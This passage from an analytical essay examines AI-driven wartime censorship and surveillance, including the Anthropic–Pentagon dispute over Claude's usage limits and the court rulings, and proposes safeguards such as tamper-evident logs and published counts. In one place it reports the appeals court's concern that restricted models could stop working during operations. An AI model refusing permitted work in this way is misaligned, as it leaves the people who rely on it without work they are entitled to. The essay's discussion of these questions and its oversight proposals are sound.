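Some wartime restrictions would fall outside their definition of misuse, which covers violations of recognised human rights and control that serves the private interests of a few powerful actors. Human-rights treaties allow limits on speech for national security, so a rule that stops a chatbot from revealing a launcher's location would be acceptable if it is public and narrow. Using the same method to hide a failed interception in order to protect a minister would be misuse.

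A good reply to the fourth step is that citizens and journalists have AI too. Reporters used satellite images to challenge the Pentagon's account of the school strike in Minab. A small newsroom can have a model read thousands of pages of contracts, or compare domestic war coverage with foreign coverage to find what is missing. Governments once had most of the trained readers, but that advantage has shrunk.

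Access to data has not become more equal in the same way. A reporter and an intelligence service can run the same model, but only the service has the intercepted calls, the location records and the power to demand more. It can also cut off the reporter's access to data. When Planet Labs withheld its pictures of the Middle East at the US government's request in April 2026, newsrooms still had their software but could no longer get the images. AI narrows the gap between state and citizen when the data is public, but widens it when the state controls the data.

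### Are the companies the greater danger?

Another objection is that the worry concerns the wrong institution. Meta, not an army, set the lowest thresholds during the Gaza war. Ball and Hackemann say the companies that train large models have the most direct control over what chatbots can say. They cite Elon Musk's public promises to "fix" answers he disliked from Grok, his company's chatbot. Grok's tone changed soon afterwards.

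Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that platforms have the power to decide who gets heard and must justify demoting a post just as they must justify removing it. Most theories of free speech concentrate on removal. In his view, leaving a post up but no longer recommending it can defeat the purpose of speaking almost as thoroughly, because most people post to reach others. He adds that nobody is owed a large audience, since that would force other people to listen.

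Brown's point applies to a wartime government. A rule against deleting lawful posts would not stop the government from asking a platform to make them hard to find, and their authors might never know.

American law protects companies here more than users. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected Texas and Florida's attempts to restrict platforms' moderation, treating the choice of what to display as the company's own expression. The ruling should make it hard for a president to order a platform to hide news of a defeat, but it does not prevent the company from agreeing when an official asks. Meta, for example, has granted more than 90% of Israel's removal requests.

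Companies and states hold different kinds of power. Meta can't arrest anyone, and users can leave, though they lose their audience if they do. A government can prosecute people, but voters can remove it. The two are most dangerous together, when officials want something suppressed and a company can do it without a public order that anyone could challenge. Brown suggests limiting the size of platforms, or using public grants to support many forums with different recommendation systems. He does not want states to choose the systems, because that control would invite abuse.

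### Does the advantage keep anyone in power?

The last step of the argument is the weakest if "the power" means holding office. President Wilson's party lost both chambers of Congress in November 1918, after nineteen months of war and some of the harshest speech laws in American history. Winston Churchill lost the British election of July 1945. Both governments had controlled war news, and voters turned against them anyway. Those systems were crude, and Britain's let party politics continue, but no studied case shows a democratic government using wartime censorship to win elections it would otherwise have lost. The closest case is Roosevelt's 1944 reelection, when the press did not report his failing health, but nobody can say whether reporting it would have changed the result.

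This step in the argument is stronger if "the power" means the monitoring itself. Officials who want a surveillance law renewed can tell legislators about secret successes that opponents cannot check. One example is the government's figure for how much of the president's intelligence briefing draws on Section 702. People who fear being watched may also be slower to object, although experiments mostly find small effects. A legislature can vote a government out and leave its surveillance system running for the next one, which is roughly what happened with the NSA's programmes between Presidents Bush and Obama.

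This narrower version requires only an informed agency, an uninformed legislature and a system that costs little to keep, not a universal ratchet. All three conditions are common, so the argument that monitoring becomes entrenched is considerably stronger than the argument that rulers do.

### Anthropic's refusal

The first step is that software cannot refuse, but a company that supplies it can, as Anthropic did during the winter of 2025–26. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The military's terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

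These prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the military used the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance of Americans and autonomous killing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI changes what surveillance of Americans can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". He also argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services must permit any lawful use.

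Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called the company's concerns understandable but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. If Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Together, the threats treated the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

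Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. OpenAI, a rival, reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours, according to Huamani (2026) in *Judge*. The war with Iran began the following day. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon began cancelling contracts and removing Claude from its systems.

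The government's case has force in a democracy because Congress and elected officials decide what the armed forces may do, and a company's executives answer to neither. If a supplier can forbid a lawful use, a private firm is setting military policy. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a group close to the administration that filed a brief for the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of a product on which operations depend. Government lawyers also argued in court that AI models are too large and opaque for the department to inspect as it would hardware.

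The word "lawful" is the weak point in an agreement to allow all lawful uses. The NSA's bulk collection of telephone records counted as lawful for years because a secret court had approved it, so a supplier that had agreed to all lawful uses in 2006 would have had no ground for objecting to it. But a company may also refuse a use for bad reasons, and the public cannot vote out its board.

### Two courts, two answers

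Hegseth had used two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, temporarily blocking the designation made under the first statute and the president's order to the agencies. The administration then removed the labels and cleared the way for government staff and contractors to use Claude, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*.

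In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it the notice and hearing that the Fifth Amendment requires. The government had withdrawn its main technical claim, that Anthropic kept a back door into models it had delivered. Its remaining argument was that it could no longer trust the company, partly because of what Anthropic had said to the press. Lin wrote that the record suggested the government wanted to make a public example of the company, not that it feared sabotage. She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking a contract with Anthropic after the designation.

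Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She ruled against eight agencies besides the Pentagon, including the Treasury and the State Department, but found that several others had made no final decision, according to MeriTalk. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means. The government was expected to appeal.

The second case, under a 2018 law on supply chain security, went straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. On 8 April three judges refused to suspend the designation. They weighed the financial harm to one company against the risk of judges managing how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict", a phrase quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The war thus helped the government's case, although the dispute had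 started in peacetime.

On 25 September the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law defines a supply chain risk partly as the danger that someone will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system to "deny" its use. Anthropic argued that this applied only to hostile actors. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, read the words as not requiring a bad motive. The two judges relied on instances in which restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes their concern that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly during military operations.

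The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not the company's opinions. It held that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered subversive acts carried out by deception, and warned that the majority's reading would make any contractor willing to enforce a usage limit a certain risk. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief for Anthropic, makes the same criticism at length. The ruling can be read more narrowly, since it concerns what the Pentagon may buy, and a department can ordinarily stop buying a product it distrusts. But the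 supply chain label goes further, because it also covers what contractors use.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request and warned that the ruling threatens all defence contractors (Vincent 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). The petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, both Lin's ruling and the appeals court's ruling stand, and the designation under the 2018 law remains.

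The dispute was over contract terms, not a known surveillance programme, so it cannot show whether the Pentagon would have used Claude to watch Americans. But it shows how long one supplier's refusal holds up a determined customer. By June the Pentagon had moved about two-thirds of its work from Claude to other systems, mainly OpenAI's and Google's. In September it planned to have all classified work off Claude by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A supplier's refusal is a weaker check than a workforce's, because the government needs only one willing company, and may not need any if an open model is good enough for the job.

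### Safeguards for software

Ball and Hackemann recommend competition between models, better audits, public education and more reflection by researchers. These would help against a company or government that slants chatbots, but they would not shut down a monitoring system. More specific rules could address particular steps of the argument, and a parliament would do best to pass them along with the wartime law, before anyone depends on the software.

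**Deletion duties** respond to the argument that emergency information controls do not end by themselves. The law should set a date by which the state must delete stored messages, scores and lists of suspects, and must make its suppliers and foreign partners delete their copies. France's 60-day limit on the data behind an alert is a precedent. The duty must also cover classifiers trained on the messages. Deletion can destroy evidence of abuse, so a court should first receive a sealed sample that victims can ask it to open.

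**Published counts** reduce the gap between what the state knows about the public and what the public knows about the state. Each month the censor would report how many messages the software scanned, flagged, held back and later released, broken down by language and by the rule applied. Independent reviewers would check a random sample and publish the share of wrong flags. Monthly totals would be of little use to an enemy, though a government could fairly delay figures for a single city under attack. Israel's yearly totals are useful even though they are poor statistics, but a censor can hide a lot by leaving out the months and the reasons. Parliament should receive the counts before it votes on renewal, so that legislators do not have to rely on the agency's own account of its successes.

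**Outside logs** partly replace the witnesses lost when software replaces human censors. Each time the software acts, it records the time, the score, the threshold, the instructions in force and the action taken. Each entry also contains a short code calculated from the previous entry, so altering an old entry changes every later code. The censor sends the latest code to a court every day, which lets the court detect any change to earlier entries.

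The entries can hold a code in place of each message, calculated from the message with a secret key that the court keeps. A person who submits a missing post would then be able to find out whether the state held it back. The platforms and telecom companies should keep a matching log of what they hand over, because otherwise a ministry could run a second, unrecorded model on the same feed.

A **restored thresholds** rule would address wartime settings that remain in place unnoticed after the war. On the first day of the emergency, the state and any platform that changes its moderation for the war would file their existing thresholds and instructions with a regulator. The wartime settings would expire on a fixed date unless someone publicly renewed them. Under such a rule, outsiders would know whether Meta ever reversed its October 2023 settings.

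Companies replace their models often, so a moderation threshold set before the war may have a different effect by the time the war ends. A regulator could instead compare what the system hides by running the same several thousand test posts, in every language the country uses, before the emergency and again afterwards. If the system hides 60 of them before the war and 200 after it, the increase would need an explanation.
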